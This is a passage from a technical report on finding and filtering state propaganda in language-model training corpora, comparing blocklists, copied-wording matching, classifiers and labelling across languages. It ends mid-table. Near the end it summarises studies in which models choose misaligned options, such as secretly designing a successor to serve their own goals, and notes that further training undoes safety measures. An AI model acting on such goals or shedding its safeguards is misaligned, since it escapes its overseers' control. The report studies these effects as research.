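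Blocklists have also done badly on Russian narratives. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, ran 360 queries in nine languages on four search engines. Half of the queries repeated a Russian narrative, such as "Western sanctions are ruining Europe's economy", and half asked about the same subject neutrally. Trained coders read 2,183 of the resulting pages in English translation and judged that 388 supported the narrative. A blocklist merged from four public collections of propaganda sites caught 35% of those 388 pages, and 43% of the pages it flagged were among them.

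Of the supporting pages that the blocklist missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news organisations, governments, international bodies or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that sanctions were hurting Europe rather than Russia. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that a page's source is not a usable proxy for its content.

That conclusion is right for their purpose, but a developer may have a different purpose. The coders recorded whether a page supported a narrative, not whether a government helped write it. A German journalist can independently come to believe that sanctions have failed, and a filter for state-coordinated text should leave such commentary alone. Some of the blocklist's wrong flags may also be pages on Russian state sites that didn't support the narrative. These would count as errors in this test even though the blocklist had identified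 the publisher correctly.

### Copied wording

The 2025 study of scripted news by Waight and colleagues identified scripts by how they spread. According to SCCEI, the researchers took articles from 46 Chinese newspapers, grouped those that were nearly identical and appeared on the same day, and looked for groups that covered at least ten papers. Ordinary syndicated items, such as weather reports and football results, rarely formed groups that large. The researchers then checked the pattern against more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives.

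The directives came from China Digital Times, a site that publishes leaked censorship and propaganda orders. The site warns that the wording may not be exact, because officials sometimes give orders by telephone or in person and journalists write them down later. The date listed may also be when the order leaked rather than when it was issued. A directive can confirm that an article was scripted, but the lack of one proves little, since most orders presumably never leak.

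Once researchers have a collection of scripts, they can search any corpus for the same five-word sequences, as they did in the audit of CulturaX. The two research assistants who checked samples for copying in that audit agreed on 88.2% of pairs. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even the weakest matches usually involved copying, so the method is fairly precise at finding reused wording. Its recall is unknown because nobody has a complete collection of state-coordinated text.

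Developers would find it hard to use the same method for other countries. In a country with a free press, most large groups of identical articles are wire copy. Thirty American newspapers may print the same Associated Press report because it is good and they have already paid for it. In China, leaked directives helped the researchers distinguish articles that newspapers were ordered to print from those they chose to print, but nothing similar is available for most other governments.

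### Classifiers

To detect propaganda with a classifier, a developer collects documents that people have marked as propaganda or not, trains a model to predict the marks, and runs it on new documents. What the model learns depends on what the marks mean, and researchers have used at least three kinds of mark.

One kind of detector marks persuasion techniques, such as name-calling or appeals to fear. Da San Martino and colleagues (2019) produced the standard dataset, in which people marked the passages of news articles that used these techniques. In *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus all did worse on this dataset than a much smaller model trained for the task.

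Even a perfect detector of propaganda techniques would be a poor way to find state text, because an opinion column in an independent newspaper may be full of loaded language, while a scripted state report on heavy rain contains none. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people marked 70% of French propaganda articles and 20% of mainstream ones as subjective. A filter that removed every article marked subjective would delete 20% of the mainstream news and miss 30% of the propaganda.

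Another method labels articles by outlet, so that every article from a known propaganda site counts as propaganda. This produces large datasets with little effort. Heppell and colleagues (2023), for instance, collected about 14,000 articles in seven languages from two pro-Russian sites. Classifiers trained on such labels can get very high scores, and *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* reports a test accuracy of 99.7% for English. The paper warns that a score this high suggests the classifier may not work on other datasets. If the test articles come from the same sites as the training articles, the classifier can score well by recognising a site's usual subjects or house style, which would not help it with sites outside the training data.

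The coders' marks in SWARM record whether a page supports a particular narrative. Tonneau and colleagues gave language models the page and a yes-or-no question, with no training examples. They also trained three smaller classifiers on the marks. The table shows the combined results for all nine languages, using the English translations.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
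| SetFit (best trained classifier) | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The trained classifiers had few examples to learn from and read only the beginning of each page. The smaller language models flagged too many pages because they tended to treat any page on a narrative's subject as supporting it. This happened most often with questions such as whether Western media censor important information, which a page can discuss without taking Russia's side. The models also missed some pages that did support a narrative, mostly on economic subjects, where a writer can imply that Russia is coping well without stating it. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies in which language models over-predicted propaganda or were biased when judging anti-American material.

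Models newer than GPT-5.4 may do better, but the coders' disagreements make it hard to measure how much. Two coders read each page, and a third settled the 16% of cases where they disagreed. They disagreed on about a quarter of the pages when judging support for the narrative that the Russian economy is stable and able to prosper despite sanctions, and on about 4% for the narrative that the Ukrainian army is weak because of gay soldiers. The third coder usually decided that the page did not support the narrative. People also tend to mistake discussion of a claim for agreement with it, though less often once someone checks their work.

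### Accounts that act together

Social media investigators often ignore the content of posts and look at behaviour. They record each post's account name, time and any links, then count how often each pair of accounts shared the same link within a few seconds of each other. They connect the pairs that do this repeatedly to form a network, and examine its dense clusters by hand.

The method looks for accounts that act together more often than chance would explain. If two accounts both share an article on the same day at independent, random times, the chance that they do so within ten seconds of each other is about 20/86,400, or one in 4,320. If they do it five times in a week, chance is an unlikely explanation. But people don't post at random times. Fans react together to a goal, a newspaper's own accounts publish on a shared schedule, and activists follow a campaign's instructions to post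 at noon. The method flags all of these, so someone still has to establish whether a government is behind the activity.

The accuracy of detection is hard to measure because investigators seldom have a confirmed list of a government's accounts. Researchers studying China's pro-government commenters long relied on rumours and accusations, until leaked emails from a district propaganda office in Jiangxi province showed which posts the office had arranged.

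### Which signals survive in a training corpus

Most of the evidence that investigators of accounts use is missing from a corpus like CulturaX or FineWeb.

| Signal | Is it in the corpus? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Yes | Extraction keeps the main text |
| Web address | Usually | It sits in a separate field, and some collections lack it |
| Publication date | Sometimes | It survives if the text includes it, but the crawl may be much later |
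| Number of copies | Partly | Deduplication deletes most copies |
| Links to other pages | Rarely | Extraction usually keeps a link's words and drops its target |
| Account names and posting times | Almost never | They are not part of an article's text |

The loss of copies matters most for detecting scripts. The newspaper study found them because many papers printed the same article on the same day, but a deduplicated corpus may keep one copy of an article that thirty papers printed, with no record of the others. The program that removes duplicates has already grouped the copies, so a developer could save each group's size and addresses before deleting anything. This would take little extra work and preserve some of the best evidence. The developer could also recover the links from Common Crawl's raw pages. Neither step recovers account data, so detecting coordinated accounts is useful mainly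 for finding suspicious websites, whose addresses can then go on a list.

### When fewer than half the flags are right

State-coordinated text is rare, so even an accurate classifier can produce more wrong flags than right ones. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of state-coordinated documents (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 98% of the rest (its specificity). A developer runs it on the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX and, for simplicity, counts only the 1.64% that matched state text as state-coordinated.

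| | State-coordinated | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2.95 million | 3.73 million |
| Not flagged | 0.16 million | 182.66 million |

The classifier flags about 6.7 million documents, and only 44% of its flags are right. In general, if *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *π* the share of documents that are state-coordinated,

precision = *sπ* / (*sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*))

Reaching 90% precision at the same sensitivity would require a specificity of about 99.8%, or one wrong flag for every 570 ordinary documents. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a classifier that never flagged anything would be 98.36% accurate on this corpus.

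Losing 3.73 million documents out of 186 million would remove only about 2% of the total, but the wrong flags probably wouldn't be spread evenly across topics. They would fall more often on writing about Chinese politics than on recipes or football reports, and would catch some of the independent writing that a developer most wants to keep.

One remedy is to run the classifier only where state text is common. For the political keyword with the highest match rate, 23.98% of documents matched. With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision there would be about 94%. For the keyword with the lowest rate, 3.28%, precision would be 62%.

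These figures are optimistic, because political documents are harder to classify. In the SWARM test, the 1,795 pages that didn't support a narrative were all search results for queries about the narratives. GPT-5.4's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 99 of them, a specificity of about 94.5%. If the hypothetical classifier's specificity fell to 90% on political documents, its precision would be 75% for the most heavily matched keyword and 24% for the least. The developer should therefore test a classifier on political text from the corpus itself, including criticism of the government.

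### What a filter would wrongly remove

Some of these removals are detector errors, such as flagging a critic who quotes the government. In other cases, the detector correctly identifies state-written text, but deleting it would still be a mistake.

Laws and court records are the clearest example of material that a filter could remove by mistake. Chinese government and court sites supply about 3.1 million documents in CulturaX. Waight and colleagues did not sort these documents by type, but such sites publish statutes, judgments and notices along with speeches. A blocklist that included these sites would remove much of what a model could learn about Chinese law.

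Scripted news also contains facts. SCCEI reports that about 20% of scripted articles are about crime and crises and 4% about everyday matters. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scripts gave case counts and described treatments, unemployment and aid. In the weeks before the Wuhan lockdown in January 2020, the 708 newspapers in the study together published fewer than 50 articles a day about the disease, and nearly all of those articles were scripted. Filtering out scripted articles would therefore remove almost all of these papers' coverage of the start of the pandemic.

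Keeping those articles unlabelled also has a drawback, since it hides the government's role in them. The 2025 study found that the government used scripting to shape, constrain and delay information during the crisis. A historian would want to know both what the newspapers reported in early January and that the government controlled it. Labelling the articles would serve that purpose better than deleting them or leaving them unlabelled.

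Text matching can flag independent newspapers that use state wire copy. A newspaper in another country may reprint a Xinhua report about a trade agreement, or quote several paragraphs of it in a longer story. If the developer deletes the whole page, it also deletes the newspaper's own reporting.

A filter can also remove critics who quote the official line at length. Suppose a script and a rebuttal are each 1,000 words long. If the rebuttal reproduces a continuous passage of 250 words, the two share 246 of their 996 five-word sequences, and their similarity is about 0.25. That is above the 0.2 cut-off in the CulturaX audit, so a filter would remove the rebuttal. If it quotes only 100 words, the similarity is about 0.1 and the filter would keep it. The filter would therefore tend to remove the most thorough rebuttals. China Digital Times is an extreme case, because it reproduces the government's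 orders to expose them. Its archive helped researchers identify scripts, but a classifier that looked for official language could easily flag it.

A filter for all state media would also delete public broadcasters, so small languages such as Norwegian Nynorsk would lose text. In FineWeb-2, state media supply 6.8% of pages in Māori and 6.4% in Scottish Gaelic, and Li and colleagues found that none of these pages came from controlled outlets.

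### Vaccination schedules

Official text can influence a model in ways most people would welcome. Waight and colleagues tested this with childhood vaccination schedules, which resemble scripted news because a health ministry is the main authority on its country's schedule, many sites repeat it in nearly the same words, and it appears in the national language.

The researchers collected 1,128 recommended vaccine doses from 59 countries. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, how many months old a child should be for a particular dose. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the exact month. The models most often gave the American schedule, whatever the language. Even when a country's recommendation differed from the American one, they gave the American answer 50.8% to 68.8% of the time.

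To look for the influence of other health ministries, the researchers focused on the 487 doses for which the national and American schedules differed. A model was more likely to give the national answer when a larger share of the language's speakers lived in that country. For GPT-4o, the estimated chance of this was 8% for a country with 60% of its language's speakers and 16.8% for one with 98%. The model sometimes also named the country's health ministry as its source without being asked.

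The researchers found this pattern for state media, but here the official influence helps the user. A parent in a country with its own schedule needs to know when the local clinic will offer the next dose, and an answer based on the American schedule could be wrong by months. A detector that treated repeated official wording as a sign of propaganda might well flag the local schedule. Removing it from the training data would probably make the model even more dependent on American pages, though the researchers did not test this.

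The effect is modest, and a model that is right 16.8% of the time is not a safe source of medical advice. The comparison is also correlational, so countries whose languages are spoken mainly within their borders may differ in other ways that affect the answers. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat consistency alone as evidence of manipulation. A detector also needs to consider the subject and whether independent sources dispute the claim.

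### Error rates across languages

The SWARM results show how much accuracy varies between languages. The last column of the table shows agreement between the human coders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Language | Pages supporting a narrative | Blocklist F1 | GPT-5.4 F1 | Coder agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 36% | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| German | 21% | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
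| English | 20% | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Arabic | 18% | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Portuguese | 17% | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Ukrainian | 15% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Spanish | 14% | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Polish | 10% | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 8% | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The blocklist's performance varied far more across languages than the language model's. It did best in Russian and was close to useless in German and Hindi. A developer who tested a blocklist only on Russian pages would greatly overestimate how well it worked in other languages.

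Part of the variation comes from the F1 measure itself, which tends to be higher where supporting pages are common. A detector that flagged every page would score 0.53 in Russian and 0.15 in Hindi. The Hindi scores also rest on only 17 supporting pages, so one or two different decisions would change them noticeably. Translation seems to matter little, since F1 changed by at most 0.02 when Tonneau and colleagues gave the models the original pages instead of English translations.

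All nine languages have at least tens of millions of speakers. State media make up the largest share of web text in much smaller languages, such as Uyghur and Turkmen, where a classifier could be far less accurate. Detection is therefore least tested in the languages where a wrong decision would remove the largest share of the text.

Source lists are also fewer and shorter outside English. English Wikipedia's editors keep a list of frequently discussed sources, but D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues note in *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) that only 12 other language editions have one and that the English list is by far the most extensive. They tried to fill the gap with a model that predicts a site's reliability from editors' behaviour, such as how long a citation to the site survives in an article. Its F1 score, averaged over reliable and unreliable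 sites, was about 0.80 in the languages with the most active editors and 0.65 in the middle group. Results varied in the smallest editions. The model could help a developer decide which sites to check by hand, but it predicts reliability rather than state control, and a state-controlled source such as a government statistics office may be highly reliable.

### Paraphrase and translation

Text matching works well on Chinese propaganda scripts because the government wants newspapers to print its exact words. SCCEI reports that newspapers have become more likely to reprint scripts verbatim. A covert network has reason to vary its wording, because identical articles on a hundred sites make the connection between the sites easier to find.

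Five-word matching quickly fails as an article is reworded. If a writer replaces a random share *q* of the words one for one, a five-word sequence survives with probability (1 − *q*)⁵, because all five words must stay unchanged. Replacing 10% of the words leaves about 59% of the sequences intact, and replacing 20% leaves 33%. At about 28%, the similarity falls below the 0.2 cut-off. A writer who knows how the detector works can change every fifth word, which leaves no sequence intact. Translation has the same effect.

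Language models can do this rewriting at almost no cost, and at least one covert operation probably uses them. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) studies French articles from Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that spreads invented or reframed news largely through CopyCop, a network of sites that look like news outlets. Its analysis suggests that the operators most likely used models from Meta's Llama 3 family.

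Detectors can compare meaning instead of wording. *Quantifying Narrative Similarity Across Languages* develops a measure of whether two articles tell the same story, and uses it to track Russian claims about a Ukrainian bioweapons programme across mainstream and fringe American news sites. This can catch paraphrases and translations, but a match in meaning is weaker evidence of who wrote the text than a match in wording. Two articles can tell the same story because one copied the other, because both writers believe it, or because one is reporting what the other said.

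Another approach is to look for patterns in the text itself. *Propaganda Forensics* compares the Storm-1516 articles with human-written ones from the French newspaper *Ouest-France* for vagueness, sentiment and sourcing. But the Storm-1516 articles are probably machine-written, so a classifier trained on the two collections could learn to recognise a language model's style instead of propaganda.

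*When Agents Persuade* (2026) ran a propaganda detector on articles that three language models had written, some as propaganda and some as ordinary text. The detector wrongly flagged none of GPT-4o's ordinary articles, 14.4% of Llama 3.1's and 24.5% of Mistral 3's. It also missed 23% of the propaganda that Llama 3.1 wrote, but only 1% of the other two models'. Such uneven error rates would be a serious flaw in a filter, because many honest writers now use language models too, and whether their articles stay in the corpus could depend on which model they used.

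## Experiments with removing unwanted text before training

A developer who accepts these error rates can delete whatever the detector flags and train on the rest. No published experiment appears to have tested how this changes a model's answers, which would require training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes state media. At least two developers have filtered propaganda out of the training data for real models, and researchers have run controlled experiments on other kinds of unwanted text, such as medical writing and abuse from the forum 4chan.

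### Models built with a propaganda filter

TildeOpen, a Latvian model for 34 European languages, comes closest to an experiment on filtering out state propaganda. Bergmanis and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, and they know of no earlier model whose training data was filtered for state propaganda. They did not train an unfiltered version for comparison because a second run would have cost too much. They also found no suitable bias tests for most of the languages, and they warn that the model may still reproduce Russian propaganda.

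Lapa is a Ukrainian model built on Google's Gemma 3. Its developers state on the project's page, Lapa LLM, that tests with propaganda questions show that filtering works in both pretraining and later instruction training. Lapa LLM's *Release of SOTA Ukrainian LLM and Datasets* includes a classifier called "manipulative-score-model". But the developers only continued Gemma's pretraining. They told the Ukrainian site dev.ua that they added 35 billion tokens to a model Google had already trained on about 6 trillion. Their filter therefore covered about 0.6% of the model's pretraining data.

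In an outside audit, *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared Gemma 3 with three models built on it, including the Ukrainian-oriented Lapa and the Russian-oriented Saiga. They asked the models in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten disputed wartime narratives, such as the claim that Russians and Ukrainians are "one people". When the questions were in Russian, Lapa's answers resisted the Russian narratives least and Saiga's rejected them most strongly. The models differ in much besides filtering, so the audit can't show that Lapa's filter failed. It does suggest that developers should test a filtered model in the language of the propaganda as well as that of the model's users.

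### Making a model ignorant of a subject

The most thorough experiment removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject.

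The stricter filter deleted every document the program flagged, which was 8.42% of the main corpus and 9.36% of a smaller, higher-quality collection used at the end of training. A milder version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the smaller collection and kept almost half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

The filtered models did no worse on general benchmarks. On one version of the biology test, in which a model had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they scored no better than chance. The researchers then trained them on 305 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best post-training safeguards. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to quickly undo those safeguards, but it did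 not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

Filtered models did well when the question included a biology abstract that contained the answer. Similarly, a model trained without RT could still summarise an RT article that its search tool found.

The biology filter also differs from a state media filter because O'Brien and colleagues tried to delete a subject wherever it appeared, while blocking Xinhua deletes only one party's account of Chinese politics. Their result applies more directly to topic filters such as Tilde's, and to claims that hardly anyone discusses outside state outlets.

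### Removing words instead of documents

Deleting a whole document also discards acceptable text when only part of it is unwanted, such as a few stock official phrases in a county notice. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

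In one version, called loss masking, the model still reads the unwanted tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the notation for pretraining, each token gets a weight of its own:

Σ over documents *d* of Σ over tokens *t* of *w*(*d*, *t*) × −log *p*(*t* | earlier tokens of *d*)

The weight *w*(*d*, *t*) is zero for a medical token and one for every other token. In the other version, a placeholder replaces the medical tokens, so they never appear in the model's input.

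Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by estimating how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model, it was about 30 times less when they removed documents and over 7,000 times less when they replaced tokens. Both figures grew with model size. Models with either filter scored near chance on two medical exams, while their scores in unrelated subjects barely changed. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, which is close to medicine.

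A document filter may delete articles by critics who quote a government script at length. Loss masking could keep those articles in the training data. The model would read the quotation but learn to predict only the critic's reply. No one has tried this with propaganda, and it would require a detector that can find where the quotation starts and ends.

The experiments on labelling errors are less encouraging. The researchers' best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. They then flipped some of its decisions at random. If a classifier is right with probability *a* and each decision flips with probability *r*, the error rate becomes

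1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − (1 − *a*)*r*

With *a* = 0.89 and *r* = 0.1, the error rate rises from 11% to about 19%. Even small increases above 11% made filtering much less effective, though further errors mattered less once the rate was high.

Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still make a good filter if the developer sets it to remove anything doubtful and trains a large enough model on what remains. The resulting model performs somewhat worse on everything. *DETER* (2026), a paper on another way to suppress knowledge during pretraining, shows how much text such strict filtering can remove. The classifier setting with the best F1 score would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus, so the researchers chose a stricter one that removed 20% of all tokens. They warn that a filtered model's ignorance fades quickly when even a few of the target documents get through.

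Medical text is also easier to recognise than state-coordinated text, because it uses medical words whoever wrote it. In the SWARM test, even the stronger language model missed about three in ten of the pages that supported a Russian narrative. A filter that missed that many pages would be unlikely to prevent a model from learning the content it was meant to remove.

### When adding bad text helped

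Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether a model can be better off with abusive text in its training data, whereas the researchers discussed so far assumed that a model is better off without unwanted text. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a growing amount of text from 4chan, which made up 0% to 25% of the mixture in steps of five percentage points. Because the amount of clean text stayed the same, having less of it could not explain any harm. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

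The reasoning behind the experiment concerns how models store concepts. A concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activity, and because there are more concepts than dimensions, directions overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept *j*:

*E*(*i*) = max |*v*(*i*) · *v*(*j*)|

Here each *v* is a direction of length one, so two directions at right angles have an overlap of 0 and two at 60 degrees have an overlap of 0.5. In a toy model, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and adding examples of it reduced the entanglement. If toxicity is badly entangled, pushing a model away from it also disturbs unrelated abilities.

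The researchers steered the models. They found the directions in a model's activity that separate toxic from harmless text, then shifted the activity away from the toxic side while the model wrote. The table shows toxicity, scored from 0 to 100, on two sets of prompts, and the model's loss on ordinary text, where lower is better.

| Training data | Steering | Toxigen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
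|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model that had read 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it became less toxic than the clean model at almost the same loss, although the two rows with losses of 2.88 and 2.85 are about equal on the second set of prompts. Strong steering made the model much worse at predicting text. Its loss of 3.23 is equivalent to choosing among about 25 equally likely next tokens, compared with 13 for the clean model without steering. The benefit of including toxic text peaked at around 10% of the training data.

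The benefit also depends on the post-training method. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on sample answers, the two scored almost the same on the Toxigen prompts, with 37.6 for the 10% model and 39.3 for the clean one. When they trained on pairs of better and worse answers, the 10% model scored 27.5 and the clean one 38.9. A developer who keeps bad text in the corpus is therefore relying on the right kind of later training, and without it the model is worse.

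State media might work the same way. A model that has read a lot of official Chinese prose may form a clearer concept of it, which a developer could use to steer the model away from its tone. But unlike abuse, a scripted report on rainfall can't be recognised as state media from its words. State text also makes up under 2% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, far below the 10% that worked best with 4chan data.

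### Knowledge and disposition

The results of *Deep Ignorance* and the 4chan experiment seem to conflict, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation. Filtering works well against precise knowledge, such as how to modify a virus, because a model can learn it only from the few documents that contain it. Filtering works less well against what they call propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, because a model can behave that way without knowing any particular fact. A model may even need to have seen bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. They present this explanation as speculation, although it fits their own tests of models that another team had trained without toxic text. Those models did not consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones.

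In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether filtering training text can remove a disposition from a model. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and the researchers wanted to know whether training on them makes a model behave the same way. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and gave them scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as secretly designing a successor to serve the model's own goals.

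| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus about 1% stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering did reduce the disposition, so the distinction between knowledge and propensity is one of degree. But it discarded 9.3% of the pretraining data, and adding a much smaller amount of new text worked far better. Doing both worked about as well as adding text alone. Adding text had an advantage on the main questions because the added stories matched their scenarios, but it did just as well on the held-out questions, whose scenarios the stories didn't match.

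The researchers also tried adding stories in which AI misbehaves, which made up about 1% of the training data. This raised misaligned choices on the main questions from 45% to 51% at first, but after post-training that model behaved better than the one trained on unfiltered data. This resembles the 4chan result. It did not hold for every way of adding the stories, and some models trained on them late in training stayed worse after post-training.

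Propaganda can shape both what a model knows and how it tends to respond, so removing it should affect the two differently. The last column of this table is an inference from these experiments, since no one has tested removal on state media.

| Part of the text | Example | Likely effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Official doctrine | What "whole-process people's democracy" means | Lost if nobody else explains it |
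| Invented claim | American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine | The model repeats it less from memory, if the filter catches nearly every copy |
| Loaded vocabulary | Crimea "rejoined" Russia | The model uses it less, but also learns less about whose term it is |
| Favourable tone | Local elections are fair and just | Weaker, but other writing in the language carries it too |

Invented claims are the best target for a filter. They are precise, few independent writers repeat them as true, and leaving the originals out of training loses little. Tone is a poor target, because even the ordinary Chinese web pages in the Llama 2 experiment made the model more favourable to the government. Official doctrine is precise knowledge, so a filter could remove it effectively, but a model needs it to describe a government's position accurately.

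The success of added text in *Alignment Pretraining* doesn't carry over directly either. A developer is entitled to decide how its own model should behave and can write millions of stories to teach it, but writing millions of articles about how unfair Chinese elections are would also be propaganda. It would be more honest to add real reporting and scholarship, or documents that explain the official position and identify who holds it.

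### The case for removal

Removing state text before pretraining is the only option that doesn't depend on later training. If the text stays in the corpus, the developer has to teach the model not to adopt its views, in every language and for every government, and the effect has to survive any later changes to the model. Anyone can download an open model and train it further, and *Deep Ignorance* found that even harmless further training undid post-training safeguards. A newspaper that adapts an open model to its own archive could undo the developer's work on attribution without noticing, but this would not restore articles that were removed before pretraining.

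Filtering can also be defended on principle. In a training corpus, how often a statement appears serves as evidence of how people write and what they believe. A government that orders thirty papers to print an article inflates that count without persuading anyone, and laws that silence the other side, such as Russia's on the war in Ukraine, skew it further. On this view, deleting the ordered copies corrects a distortion rather than censoring an opinion. The opinion stays in the corpus wherever people express it voluntarily or report that the government holds it.

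Removal also takes little work and is easier to inspect than the effects of post-training. A developer can publish the list of blocked sites for outsiders to criticise. Removal may be legally required for some outlets. Bergmanis and colleagues regard blocking the sites under EU sanctions as a legal obligation, not an editorial decision.

These arguments are strongest for covert networks and sanctioned outlets, because their addresses are known and most of their text is copied from other text. They are weaker for state-coordinated text on ordinary sites, where filtering depends on a detector. They don't justify deleting a whole topic, as Tilde did.

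### What removal costs

Filtering may make a model worse at recognising the kind of text its developer removed. In the 4chan experiment, models detected toxic text better the more of it they were trained on. Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical text distinguished medical tokens from others almost as well as unfiltered models did, but had difficulty separating neurology from infectious disease. By analogy, a model trained without state media might recognise an article as official prose but be unable to identify which state it came from. This would make the model less useful for attributing retrieved articles, for research that uses language models to find propaganda, and for building the developer's next filter.

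Filtering can also make it harder to teach a model rules about the filtered topic later. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer all others. The model whose training data had whole documents removed declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The model whose data had tokens replaced learned the rule better than the unfiltered model did. If removing whole documents of state media had the same effect, a model trained to be careful about one government's claims might become evasive about politics in general.

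Deleting text does less harm in languages that have a lot of it. Tilde's topic filter removed about 5% of Russian documents and left 77.5 billion tokens. If the deleted documents were of average length, they contained about 4 billion tokens, more than all the Macedonian (3.6 billion) or Icelandic (1.7 billion) in the same corpus. Li and colleagues traced 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 to state media. A developer could delete all of those pages and replace the lost volume by repeating the remaining text about 1.2 times. Tilde already repeats text in its smallest languages up to about 2.5 times. But repetition wouldn't restore the vocabulary, place names and local events lost with the deleted pages.

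Removing text does not necessarily make a model more capable. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models of different sizes trained on filtered and unfiltered web text. Unfiltered text gave the best result once the model was large enough and trained for long enough. The study concerned text quality, not politics, but it suggests that developers should justify a propaganda filter by its effect on political answers rather than expect it to improve the model overall.

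Filters also remove mentions of some groups more often than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven common filters to samples of English pages from Common Crawl and counted how often each removed mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. A widely used list of offensive words removed 2.3% of mentions of Western men and 4.2% of mentions of Western women. One toxicity classifier removed 0.21% and 0.89%, respectively. All five filters designed to catch harmful text removed mentions of Western women at a higher rate than mentions of Western men, partly because they flagged pages about pornographic actors. The two quality filters removed mentions of men at a higher rate.

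Most of these losses are small, and the study did not train models to see whether they matter. It also found that the filters disagreed about what was harmful, which may be more important for propaganda. One classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another had flagged, so the choice of classifier determines whose text is removed. A filter for Chinese state media would probably remove many mentions of local officials, and in Uyghur or Tibetan it might remove much of the everyday news about the people who speak those languages. Tilde dropped Russian clusters with keywords about LGBT topics because Russian law allows only hostile or official views on the subject. That rule would delete what gay Russians had written about their own lives, including anything they published before the law changed.

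## Experiments with labelling sources during training

Labelling could avoid the losses from deleting state text. No published experiment appears to have labelled state media during training and compared the model's political answers with those of a model trained without labels. But experiments that labelled toxic language, ordinary web pages and invented facts suggest that labels affect how a model writes more than what it learns as fact.

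### What the model learns from a label

During training, the model learns how likely each word is after a given label. If someone later uses it without a label, its prediction is in effect an average over the sources that could have produced the text so far:

*p*(word | text so far) = Σ over sources *s* of *p*(*s* | text so far) × *p*(word | *s*, text so far)

Suppose the next word after "In 2014 Crimea" is "rejoined" in 90% of Russian state articles and 5% of everything else. If the model assigns a 10% probability to the text being a Russian state article, it predicts "rejoined" with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 13.5%. If the text is in Russian and the probability that it is a state article rises to 60%, the probability of "rejoined" rises to 56%.

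A model that had learned the same articles perfectly without labels would give the same percentages, because the mixture of sources is the same. Labels alone therefore don't improve the answer to an unlabelled question. They can help if the developer puts a neutral label in front of every conversation, which brings the chance of a state source close to zero. Labels might also lead the model to store claims together with their sources, so that it can attribute them later without a label. Using neutral labels is an established technique, but there is little evidence that models store claims with their sources.

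The wording of the label matters too. A hypothetical Xinhua article reports that a county elected 212 deputies to its people's congress, that turnout was 93%, and that the vote proved the superiority of whole-process people's democracy. The table shows three labels a developer might put on the article.

| Label | What the model can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
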